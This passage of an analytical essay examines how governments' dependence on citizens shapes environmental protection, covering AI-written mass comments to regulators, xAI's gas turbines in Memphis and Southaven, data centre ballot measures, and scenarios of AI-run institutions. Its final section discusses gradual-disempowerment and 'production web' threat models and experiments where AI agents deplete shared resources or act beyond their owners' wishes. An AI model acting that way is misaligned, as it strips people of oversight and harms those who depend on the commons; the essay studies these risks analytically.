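Norway's voters also protect themselves better than they protect foreigners. Burning the oil and gas that Norway exports releases roughly ten times as much greenhouse gas as the country emits at home. Environmental groups challenged new drilling licences in the Arctic, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2020. Warming from these exports will mostly harm people who cannot vote in Norway and have nothing its government needs.

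### How far dependence explains the difference

China's leaders depend on their citizens, which helps to explain why they cleaned the air without facing elections. They need hundreds of millions of people to work, pay taxes and not protest, and smog threatened all three. Nigeria's military rulers could lose the cooperation of the Ogoni and still sell oil from the rest of the delta. But China was richer by 2013 than Nigeria was in the 1990s and had a far more capable state, so dependence can't account for the whole difference.

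Rulers' dependence on their people for labour and taxes also doesn't explain the timing well. China's leaders needed their people just as much in the 1990s, when they let pollution get much worse, and Soviet planners polluted the air of millions of workers they needed. On its own, this dependence may even have encouraged pollution, since factories put people to work and generated taxes. In China, it seems to have led to cleaner air only after people became richer, learned how bad the smog was and showed that they might protest.

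People can also use a government's dependence on their consent to demand policies that increase pollution. When Nigeria's elected government abolished its petrol subsidy in January 2012, the price more than doubled and a general strike shut down much of the country. Within about two weeks the government restored part of the subsidy. The Ogoni had been demanding a clean-up of oil spills for two decades with much less success. Fuel prices affected almost everyone, so the whole country could put pressure on the government, while the spills affected a small minority whose support the government didn't need.

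Elections can still give people some influence even if they pay little tax and can't organise a strike, though Nigeria shows that this may not be enough for a small group. Norway's government depends on both its taxpayers and its voters, so its record doesn't separate their effects. The experiment in China is strong evidence that publicity makes officials enforce the rules, but it didn't vary how much the government needed its citizens, so it doesn't measure the effect of that dependence.

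Changes in how oil states raise money could provide a better test, which would also be relevant to any government that might come to depend on income from AI systems. Saudi Arabia, for example, introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15 percent in 2020. If dependence on taxpayers matters, complaints about dirty air and water there should gradually carry more weight, even without elections. Any such change would be hard to attribute to the tax, because the government has also been trying to attract tourists and foreign companies, who have their own reasons to want clean cities.

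## AI in today's environmental decisions

No government yet gets most of its income from AI systems, and humans still run the companies, agencies and courts that make environmental decisions. But AI has begun to strain the processes that let affected people influence those decisions. Campaigners use it to write public comments, and officials use it to draft rules and sort comments. AI companies are also building data centres, whose demand for electricity has led to lawsuits, moratoria and election defeats.

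### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on gas water heaters and furnaces to encourage a switch to electric ones. The district had spent nearly two years developing the rules, according to KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026).

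Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, an unusually high number, its spokesperson told Canary Media. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology, used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that advocates who want an official investigation say nobody knows who paid for the campaign.

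If a resident opposes the fees and has AI write her email, the comment still represents her view. A comment sent in the name of someone who never agreed to it is a more serious problem. When the district's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written the message and knew nothing about it. Their replies suggest that some comments were sent without the named person's consent, but they don't show how many.

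It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. Two of the seven opponents would have had to switch sides for the rules to win a majority, and the board had heard other objections. Months earlier, in *Tell SoCal regulators*, Earthjustice complained that the gas industry was lobbying at the agency's public meetings and asked supporters of the rules to send the agency their own messages. Both sides were therefore trying to show the agency that they had wide support.

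Fake public comments predate today's AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a federal regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. A broadband industry campaign produced millions of the fake comments, and one college student produced more than 7 million on the other side. Officials can usually spot thousands of identical letters and treat them as one campaign. AI makes this harder because it can word every message differently.

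Regulators are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments, not count the comments like votes. But most members of the Los Angeles board are local elected officials, who have reason to care how many constituents are angry. If they learn to distrust mass emails, they may also ignore a real one from a parent whose child has asthma. Asking senders to confirm their messages would help, but would also deter some real people.

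### Who answers for a rule that AI drafts

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation, which sets fuel-economy standards and regulates pipeline safety, planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department's top lawyer told colleagues that the rules only needed to be good enough. In 2025 the *Washington Post* described another AI tool that officials were using to find regulations to abolish. An employee at the housing department said the tool had wrongly concluded that some rules went beyond the law.

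AI is also entering environmental reviews, the studies that federal agencies carry out before approving projects such as mines and power lines. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre, has built PermitAI, a set of tools that can search past reviews and help sort public comments. This could save a lot of time, since an official who spends three minutes on each of 10,000 comments would need 500 hours to read them all. But if the software misfiles 1 percent of them, officials may overlook 100 comments, one of which may contain local knowledge that nobody else has offered.

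An agency that uses AI remains legally answerable for the result and could hardly escape its duties by blaming the software. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, it must respond to significant comments and give reasons for its rules, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important problem. A 2023 change to the law on environmental reviews lets a company write the review of its own project, but the agency must evaluate the review independently and take responsibility for its contents.

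An official may not have time to check a long AI-drafted document before signing it. Courts may not catch any mistakes either, since the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews. Residents and environmental groups would have to find the errors themselves.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

The best-documented dispute over a data centre concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in early 2026. In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce unexpectedly announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in the city, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. The data centre, Colossus 1, opened that September in a former factory in South Memphis, near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had many industrial polluters. xAI powered it partly with temporary gas turbines, which it ran without air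 permits under a 364-day exemption.

In early 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center then flew over the site, found 35 turbines and threatened to sue. The county health department approved the 15 permanent turbines in July, and the temporary ones disappeared around the same time. xAI said that emissions controls would make the facility "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", WREG reported.

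The civil rights organisation NAACP and the local group Young, Gifted & Green appealed against the permit. According to the Tri-State Defender, the county's air pollution board voted 6 to 1 in December 2025 to dismiss the appeal, and the groups' lawyers complained that the board had not considered the legal merits. The health department told the board that the EPA didn't require permits for temporary turbines. A month later, the EPA said such turbines might need permits.

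Residents lost the appeal, but their campaign probably reduced the pollution. The site went from 35 turbines to 15, and the permit required emissions controls on those that stayed. xAI had described the other turbines as temporary, so it might have removed them without pressure, though perhaps not as soon.

Researchers disagree about how much the turbines polluted the neighbourhood. Batbaatar and colleagues, in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, modelled the pollution using the company's own emissions figures. They estimated that the turbines raised fine-particle pollution by about 1 percent in an area already above the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles, and two days of measurements on the ground roughly matched the model.

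Other researchers analysed satellite data for TIME and found that average nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 3 percent since June 2024, while peak levels right around the data centre had risen by 79 percent. Both studies could be correct, because they measured different pollutants and a few bad days can raise the peak without changing the average much. Weather and other polluters could explain some of the rise. Permanent air monitors would have made the question much easier to settle, but the neighbourhoods closest to the site had none.

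### The power plant across the state line

Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that as the temporary turbines left Memphis, similar ones appeared in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI was building a power plant in Southaven for its second data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Memphis. Mississippi's environmental regulator had decided turbines on trailers counted as mobile and could run for up to a year without an air permit. xAI said in January 2026 that it was running 27 turbines. The regulator counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 in July.

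The Southern Environmental Law Center calculated that the plant would emit 7 to 8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year with 59 turbines, WPLN reports. Only one power plant run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies 10 million people, emits more. The center's lawyers are suing xAI, and their estimate assumes that the turbines run full time, so actual emissions could be lower. A conventional combined-cycle gas plant reuses waste heat, which makes it about 1.5 times as efficient. It could produce the same electricity with about a third less carbon dioxide, but it would take longer to build.

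Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant, installed three air monitors and helped form a residents' group. Over four months, fine particles around her house exceeded the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. The monitors couldn't measure how much of this pollution came from the turbines. Residents have also filed a class action over the noise, which Logsdon says keeps her children awake.

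xAI also applied for a permit for 41 permanent turbines in Southaven. More than 300 people came to the public hearing, and everyone who spoke opposed the permit. Local news reports said that nobody from the state permit board attended. The board granted the permit anyway and upheld it in November 2026 after a two-day hearing, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

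The best solution may be to clean up the plant instead of closing it. A study published by the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) estimated the health damage from the permanent turbines at tens of millions of dollars. xAI earns far more than that from its data centres, since the AI company Anthropic alone agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power. The best available equipment could cut nitrogen oxide emissions from the temporary turbines by about 90 percent, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*. In Coase's terms, xAI could pay for this equipment and still be much better off, but it has little reason to do so unless someone makes it.

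### The lawsuit over the Southaven turbines

In April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI under the part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens sue polluters. In June the US Department of Justice asked to join the case and have it dismissed, calling xAI's data centre "a matter of paramount national security" because the military uses Grok. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI argued citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch can enforce federal law.

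In October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused its request to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the act, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On 30 October she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), she held that the NAACP had the right to sue, that citizen suits are constitutional and that the turbines aren't mobile sources.

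The October rulings let the case continue but didn't order xAI to turn anything off, and Brown had not yet decided whether to stop the turbines while the case proceeds. The Mississippi regulator said it wasn't a party to the case and Brown's order didn't bind it. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal Brown's refusal to dismiss the suit (Setty 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

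Delay helps xAI because the regulator has agreed to a timetable that lets the newest temporary turbines stay until July 2027, by which time the permanent plant may have replaced most of them. The NAACP could therefore win the case and still have stopped very little pollution. If xAI or the government wins on appeal, people elsewhere could find it harder to sue polluters when regulators won't act.

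Fines may not slow the company down either. The Mississippi regulator has accused xAI of starting construction at its Southaven sites without the permits it needed to protect nearby water. The company told investors that the penalty could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*, but Anthropic's payments alone would cover that in less than four hours.

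### Jobs, taxes and unfinished promises

Supporters of the Southaven project cite its economic benefits. The mayor said it could bring more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, county and schools. He expected the city's share to reach nearly a quarter of its main operating budget in 2028. George Payne, a Southaven alderman, said it was hard for any community to turn that down. The money could pay for services that residents value. It also makes the city depend on the company it may need to restrain, much as a rentier state depends on oil income, although Southaven's residents can still vote out the mayor.

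After strong public opposition, Memphis decided to spend 25 percent of the property tax from xAI's data centres, up to $100 million, on projects in nearby areas. This helped residents who wanted compensation, but KeShaun Pearson, who leads Memphis Community Against Pollution, wanted a moratorium instead. The city council gave initial approval to a temporary one in August 2026.

Voluntary promises have been less reliable. xAI said it would build a wastewater recycling plant so that its data centres would need less fresh water. The city never got a binding agreement, and xAI stopped work with the plant partly finished. The company's president said construction might restart in early 2027.

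### Agreements to keep quiet

Alderman William Jerome signed an agreement not to discuss xAI's Southaven project a few days before the company announced it. Similar agreements seem to be common. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington looked at 31 places in Virginia with existing or planned data centres and found that 25 of the local governments had signed one.

Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy agreements. Without them, landowners may raise their prices if they know a rich company wants to buy, and competitors can learn about its plans. But these agreements also keep residents from finding out about a project when it is easiest to change, before the developer has bought the land. Residents also can't use an election to influence a decision they don't know their council is making.

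### Where residents changed the outcome

Public opposition has stopped or slowed many data centre projects. Data Center Watch, a research project by the security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion worth of US projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. These totals may exaggerate the effect of opposition, because some projects could have failed for lack of power or customers.

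In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue, which would have used city water. Residents protected their water supply, but the developer then redesigned the project to use far less water for cooling and pursued it outside the city.

Voters went further in November 2026, choosing new limits or requirements for data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens had started more than half of the measures. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have long fought pollution from trucks and warehouses, nearly 80 percent of voters chose restrictions. The group Data Center Resistance claims that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about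 100 to 1, which, if even roughly right, would mean the money achieved very little.

Most of these measures are recent, and many are narrower than a full ban. Several apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

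Some governments have imposed pauses without a ballot measure. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on large new data centres in July 2026, and Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to its grid in August. In Missouri, a developer sued the city of Springfield over its moratorium. KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026) reports that a judge let it stand for now because the developer hadn't shown irreparable harm.

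### Where opposition was not enough

Other moratoria have failed. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause in spring 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. At least 15 states have considered restrictions or pauses, and about half of the proposals have failed. In October, a court blocked a moratorium in Benton County, Missouri, in a case that also involved the developer who is suing Springfield.

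A successful vote to limit data centres can also come too late, because state law often protects projects that already have approval and the limit may apply only to later ones. It may even make existing data centres more valuable, since less competition lets their owners charge higher rents. A ban in one town may also send the next data centre to a place where residents are less organised, as may have happened when xAI's turbines disappeared from Memphis and similar ones appeared in Southaven.

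Georgia's election in November 2025 had little immediate effect on the state's electricity plans. After a series of increases in electricity bills, voters replaced two Republican members of the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices and approves new power plants, with the Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard. Each won more than 60 percent of the vote. But Republicans kept three of the five seats, and in December, before the new members took office, the outgoing commission unanimously approved about 10,000 megawatts of new capacity for Georgia Power, mainly to supply data centres.

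### Cheaper bills or cleaner air

Data centres were also an issue in statewide races in 2026. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, who wants an immediate moratorium, won the race for governor of Texas. Voters had many other reasons to choose these candidates, so the results are weaker evidence of opposition to data centres than the local ballot measures are.

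Voters sometimes oppose data centres for reasons other than protecting the environment. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that their concerns included electricity costs, land use and local control. A politician could address electricity costs by making companies supply their own power. In March 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary pledge for AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" the electricity they need, and xAI signed it.

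Data centres that generate their own power could lower other customers' bills while making the air worse. When a data centre connects to the grid, millions of customers may share the cost of new power plants, which gives all of them a reason to object. Running gas turbines on site saves those customers money, but the people next door breathe the exhaust. The grid pause in Texas and the limits on power use could have the same effect if they encourage developers to generate electricity on site. The National Law Review says that such projects may be well placed to deal with the new limits. In Southaven, for example, the turbines spare other customers some of the cost of powering Colossus 2, but expose a few neighbourhoods to noise and smoke.

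## What would happen to commons under AI-run institutions

People who live beside xAI's turbines in Southaven can sue the company, speak at hearings and vote out their mayor. When these channels work, it is because the judges, officials and managers involved are people who depend on other people. If AI systems took over most of those jobs, residents might lose their influence over local air quality even if they kept all their legal rights.

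The argument that this would endanger the commons has five premises:

1. Decision-makers have protected the commons that people need mainly when they answered to the affected people, depended on them or shared the harm.
2. AI-run institutions could operate without people's labour, taxes or consent.
3. Machines don't suffer many of the harms that people do.
4. Competition penalises institutions that hold back to protect a commons.
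5. Nothing else would give AI-run institutions enough reason to protect it.

If all five are true, the commons that only people need would probably deteriorate, even if nobody intended any harm.

### Evidence from rulers who needed people

Past evidence for the first premise is strongest for local pollution. Brazilian rivers get dirtier as they approach a municipal border, beyond which people can't vote for the mayor, and Chinese factories broke pollution limits less often when people complained about them in public. The evidence is much weaker for the climate, since democracies make better promises but don't reliably emit less. Rulers have also protected commons for their own purposes. Stalin's government, for example, protected forests because they steadied the flow of rivers.

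All of these rulers needed people to some extent. Nigeria's generals could ignore Ogoni fishers, but they needed soldiers to suppress the Ogoni protests. Nobody has observed an institution that needs no people, so any prediction about one is an extrapolation from rulers who needed people less than usual. Such a prediction may be too pessimistic, because designers could give AI systems a concern for people that the generals lacked, or too optimistic, because even the worst rulers had to keep enough people alive and healthy to run the country.

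### How people could stop mattering

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them implicitly, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

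About 60 percent of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. A company therefore harms itself if it makes its workers too ill to work or its customers too poor to buy. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink, and most people would have less power to strike or boycott. Residents could refuse to buy the local factory's soap, but its sales would barely fall if it sold mainly to other automated companies.

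Governments would also need people less. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages would lose little revenue when smoke makes people too ill to work. Automated police and weapons would remove another restraint on governments, since human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. In the milder futures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to recommend, write and carry out laws.

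Retired people show that a group can keep its influence without doing much paid work or serving in the army. Many of them vote, and governments in rich countries spend heavily on their pensions. But they live among workers and soldiers whom the government still needs. Votes would be much less certain to protect people if the government needed nobody, because an election result matters only if somebody enforces it.

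Relying on AI systems doesn't have to lead to this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives and rules. By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A city that lets software run its waterworks still has control if officials can switch the software off and run the pumps themselves, but it may lose that control once the engineers who know how to run them have retired.

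### The comparison with oil states

A state that lived on income from AI would resemble a rentier state, so Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become less responsive to its citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the same comparison in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to give citizens public jobs and cheap fuel. A government that doesn't need people's taxes may still want their goodwill, and the cheap fuel that wins it also increases air pollution.

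The comparison may understate the danger, because oil can replace a government's taxpayers but not its soldiers, police or clerks, while AI systems might eventually replace all of them.

In other ways, the comparison with oil probably overstates the danger. Researchers still disagree about whether oil keeps countries undemocratic, and Norway's established institutions withstood its oil wealth. Much of the income from AI would go to countries that are already democracies, and some of them may do as well as Norway.

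An oil state can also sell its oil abroad whatever happens to its own citizens, while AI companies still sell mostly to people and to firms that serve people. Irwin and colleagues distinguish two stages of automation. In the first, labour earns a much smaller share of income, but people are still the main consumers. In the second, which they say only the most extreme forecasts include, AI systems both produce and consume resources. The oil-state comparison fits the second stage better, because during the first a government that taxes consumption has a reason to keep people able to spend. That doesn't give it a reason to protect a river they swim in for free.

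### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how such an economy might destroy the commons. In his story, competing companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and the software gradually takes over the work of managers. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outsiders.

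At first people benefit, because the web of companies sells them goods very cheaply. The low prices also make it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Once the companies stop using currencies that leave a paper trail, regulators lose track of their activities. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, the facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, to shut down. Resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, then dwindle until people can't survive.

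In another version, governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to do the same or fall behind. Critch thinks it makes little difference which jobs AI systems take first or which institution fails first, because the pressure to produce pushes every version towards the same ending.

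Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance that people will gradually hand over control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, with pollution, resource depletion and war as possible causes. The estimate is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, so it deserves much less weight than the reasoning behind it.

### Which commons machines would need

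Critch's ending depends on machines not needing what people need. This is truer of some commons than others, as a rough sorting shows.

| Commons | What people need it for | What AI-run industry would need it for |
|---|---|---|
| Stable electricity grid | Heating, lighting, hospitals | Running computers and factories, unless they generate their own power |
| River water | Drinking, fishing, irrigation | Cooling, for which it needn't be safe to drink |
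| Stable climate | Harvests, bearable heat, dry homes | Fewer floods and lower cooling costs |
| Clean air | Healthy lungs and hearts | Very little, apart from keeping dust and corrosive gases out of equipment |
| Farmland | Food | Space to build on, but not fertile soil |

Even if people and machines both need a commons, machines may need it to be clean only where they use it. When General Motors stopped using Flint's corrosive river water, it protected its engines but left residents with the same water. An AI-run data centre could likewise filter the air it takes in without cleaning the air outside.

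Oxygen is the least convincing item on Critch's list. According to the Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the concentration of oxygen in the atmosphere fell by about 0.0019 percent a year between 1992 and 2009, mainly because people burned fossil fuels. At that rate, a 1 percent loss would take about 500 years.

The total oxygen loss is also limited by the amount of fuel available to burn. *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology* (2021) estimates that burning all the fossil fuel people might ever extract would lower oxygen pressure at sea level by about 1.6 percent, roughly the change from walking up a 130-metre hill. If all photosynthesis stopped and every plant and all the organic matter in the soil decayed, oxygen pressure would fall by only 1.2 percent. Burning all that fossil fuel would endanger people through extreme heat and failed harvests long before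 they had trouble breathing.

EcoResilience Initiative, which looks for effective ways to protect biodiversity, makes a broader objection in *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*. It argues that soil, fresh water and phosphorus won't run out for thousands of years either. It says farmers can keep using depleted soil if they add fertiliser, and cities can recycle water or desalinate seawater. People would switch to these somewhat more expensive alternatives once supplies became scarce.

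This objection assumes that people can still make the switch. A city that controls its own budget can build a desalination plant when its river runs low. In Critch's story, people no longer control the factories needed to build the plant, and they may not have the money to buy the water. The objection is strong against the claim that the Earth would run out of what people need, but weaker against the claim that people would lose their share of it.

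Farmland shows how they could lose it. If solar farms produce an average of 10 watts per square metre, supplying all the electricity the world now uses would take about 350,000 square kilometres, or roughly 2 percent of the world's cropland area. If electricity use grew by 10 percent a year, it would be a hundred times as high after 48 years, and solar farms would need about twice the area of all cropland.

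Such growth might never happen, but if it did, good farmland would come under pressure well before space ran out, even though developers could use deserts, rooftops and the sea first. Suppose a field earns its owner $300 a year from wheat and $1,000 from solar panels. The owner will keep growing wheat only if its price rises a great deal. People who had lost their wages might then be unable to afford bread, though people with good incomes still could. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that land, energy and raw materials could become unaffordable for people even while entertainment became abundant.

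### How far competition punishes restraint

It is not obvious why the companies in Critch's story would keep producing until people died. Their owners are people, who need to eat and breathe. An AI manager that served them well would warn them that water was running out and help them secure more or cut production. If it didn't, the basic problem would be that it had stopped serving its owners, which competition alone wouldn't explain.

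Competition could cause harm even if AI managers obeyed their owners. Suppose each company's board fears its rivals and tells its AI chief executive to act faster, without asking for approval each time. The AI systems follow their instructions but make trade-offs the boards would have rejected if they had seen them. Every board might prefer that all the companies slow down, but none can do so alone without falling behind its rivals.

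An AI manager that is perfectly loyal to its shareholders could still pollute a town where none of them live, as many human managers have done.

The competitive disadvantage of restraint depends on its cost. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and a careless one grows by 10 percent a year while one that pays for filters grows by 9 percent. After 50 years, the careless company will be about 58 percent larger, but the careful one will still have nearly 40 percent of their combined business. Competition is likely to eliminate restraint only if restraint costs much more than this, or if the larger company can use its size to buy its rival or change the law. A rule that makes both companies buy filters removes most of the disadvantage, unless they can avoid it by moving across a border.

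AI agents may also deplete a commons that they need themselves. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same language model share a simulated energy reserve, which refilled more slowly if the agents drew it down too far. Each agent had spare electricity by day and needed more at night. It could store energy, give some to the reserve, take some out or cut its own use. It was told to keep its own electricity running and couldn't communicate with the others.

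The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as the agents needed. When the agents' needs exceeded its fastest refill rate by 20 percent, the models drew the reserve below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, which left them with less electricity later. The researchers calculated that even self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round at 95 percent of the one before.

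Human communities often protect a fishery or pasture by agreeing on rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five AI agents sharing a simulated fishery failed to do this, although they could discuss rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. They drafted laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down. In the harshest version the fishery couldn't feed all five, and people might also refuse to sacrifice a member, so the votes weren't necessarily bad judgement.

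Better design can probably correct some of these failures. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier test in which only a small fraction of models sustained a shared resource, mostly because the others couldn't reason about the long-term effects of their choices. It also cites a 2025 study in which agents did better when they explicitly considered future consequences. But foresight protects only the commons that the agents need, so an AI system that manages a power reserve wisely has no more reason to protect the air its neighbours breathe.

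### When industry becomes more productive

The earlier example of a factory and a town can show what happens if AI makes industry more productive. Let a be the factory's productive capacity, so that its owners gain ae − e² from emissions e, while residents still lose e². If w is again the weight on residents' losses and s the decision-maker's own share of the damage, the decision-maker now chooses

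e = a / (2(1 + w + s))

The table shows the effect of doubling a from 20 to 40 if none of the damage falls on the decision-maker.

| Weight on residents (w) | Capacity (a) | Emissions (e) | Owners' gain | Residents' loss | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 8 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 16 | 384 | 256 | 128 |
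| 0 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

If the decision-maker ignores the residents, doubling capacity raises their loss from 100 to 400, and society still gains nothing. If the decision-maker counts their losses in full, doubling capacity raises society's net gain from 50 to 200. The residents are still worse off unless the owners compensate them, because the residents' loss rises from 25 to 100. The owners could cover that loss in full and keep 200.

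The greater danger is that AI could raise capacity and reduce people's political weight at the same time. If a rises from 20 to 40 while w falls from 1 to 0, the residents' loss rises from 25 to 400 and the net gain falls from 50 to zero.

These figures assume that each unit of output stays as dirty as before. AI could help engineers develop cleaner technology. If this cut the damage from any given level of emissions by three quarters, the ignored town would lose 100 instead of 400. Cleaner technology can spread even where nobody represents the residents if it is also cheaper, as solar panels often are, but someone has to require a filter that only adds to costs.

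### Would people resist?

People might resist this loss of influence. Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?* for describing a society that slides into powerlessness with little organised opposition. His examples of past resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled professionals. He also imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and people who have lost jobs or independence to it.

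The ballot measures against data centres in November 2026 support Jedlička's view that people will react. But he acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking often didn't last. The British government used troops against the Luddites, and a government with automated security forces might suppress a revolt more easily. Strikes, too, work only while employers need workers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, before most people have felt much harm.

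Jedlička also doubts that people would lose influence everywhere at once, since the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions. A country that kept people in charge could protect its own rivers and farmland, but it couldn't protect the climate alone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that give up some of the economic benefits of AI could become weaker than those that don't.

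### Building concern for people into AI

Designers could give AI systems a reason to protect people who have neither votes nor useful labour by training the systems to take account of harm to people, which raises w directly. In the example with a = 40, a w of only 0.25 brings society 128 of a possible 200. An AI regulator that people had successfully trained and controlled would also not take bribes, which have often stopped democracies from enforcing their environmental laws.

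A company that buys an AI manager wants it to serve the company, and the people downstream aren't the customer. If one system spends money to protect those people and another doesn't, many companies will choose the cheaper one unless the law stops them. This is one reason Kulveit and colleagues think it wouldn't be enough to make each AI system follow its designers' intentions.

Values built into AI systems may also stay fixed while people's moral views change, as Sahoo (2026) warns in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. For example, a system that followed the priorities of Soviet planners in 1960 might still be sending the Aral Sea's water to cotton fields.

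AI could also monitor pollution better than today's agencies do. Software could compare satellite images with thousands of emissions reports every day and find leaks that no inspector has time to look for. If k is again the fraction of the damage that the decision-maker knows about, the formula becomes

e = a / (2(1 + k(w + s)))

With a = 40, w = 1 and s = 0, improving monitoring from k = 0.5 to k = 1 reduces the residents' loss from 178 to 100. But if w and s are both zero, emissions stay at 20 however good the monitoring is. Brazil's government could see from satellite images where people were clearing the Amazon, but it still eased enforcement in places that mattered to its election results. Better monitoring helps most when the public can see the findings and still has some way to punish officials who ignore them.

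### Taxes on AI

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI companies a percentage, such as 10 percent, of their sales of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. Governments would tax the service where people use it, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

This money could support people who had lost their wages, but the tax wouldn't directly make AI companies cleaner. A data centre powered by gas turbines would owe as much as one powered by wind if they sold the same services. A tax on pollution would reduce emissions more effectively. In the example with a = 40 and w = 0, a charge of 20 per unit of emissions would cut emissions from 20 to 10, the best level for society. The AI system running the factory would make this cut simply by pursuing profit, even if it gave no weight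 to the residents' welfare and the pollution didn't affect it.

Either tax will help people only if the government has some reason to use the revenue for their benefit. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state hands out the wealth that AI creates, citizens will depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and want countries to introduce token taxes before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens.

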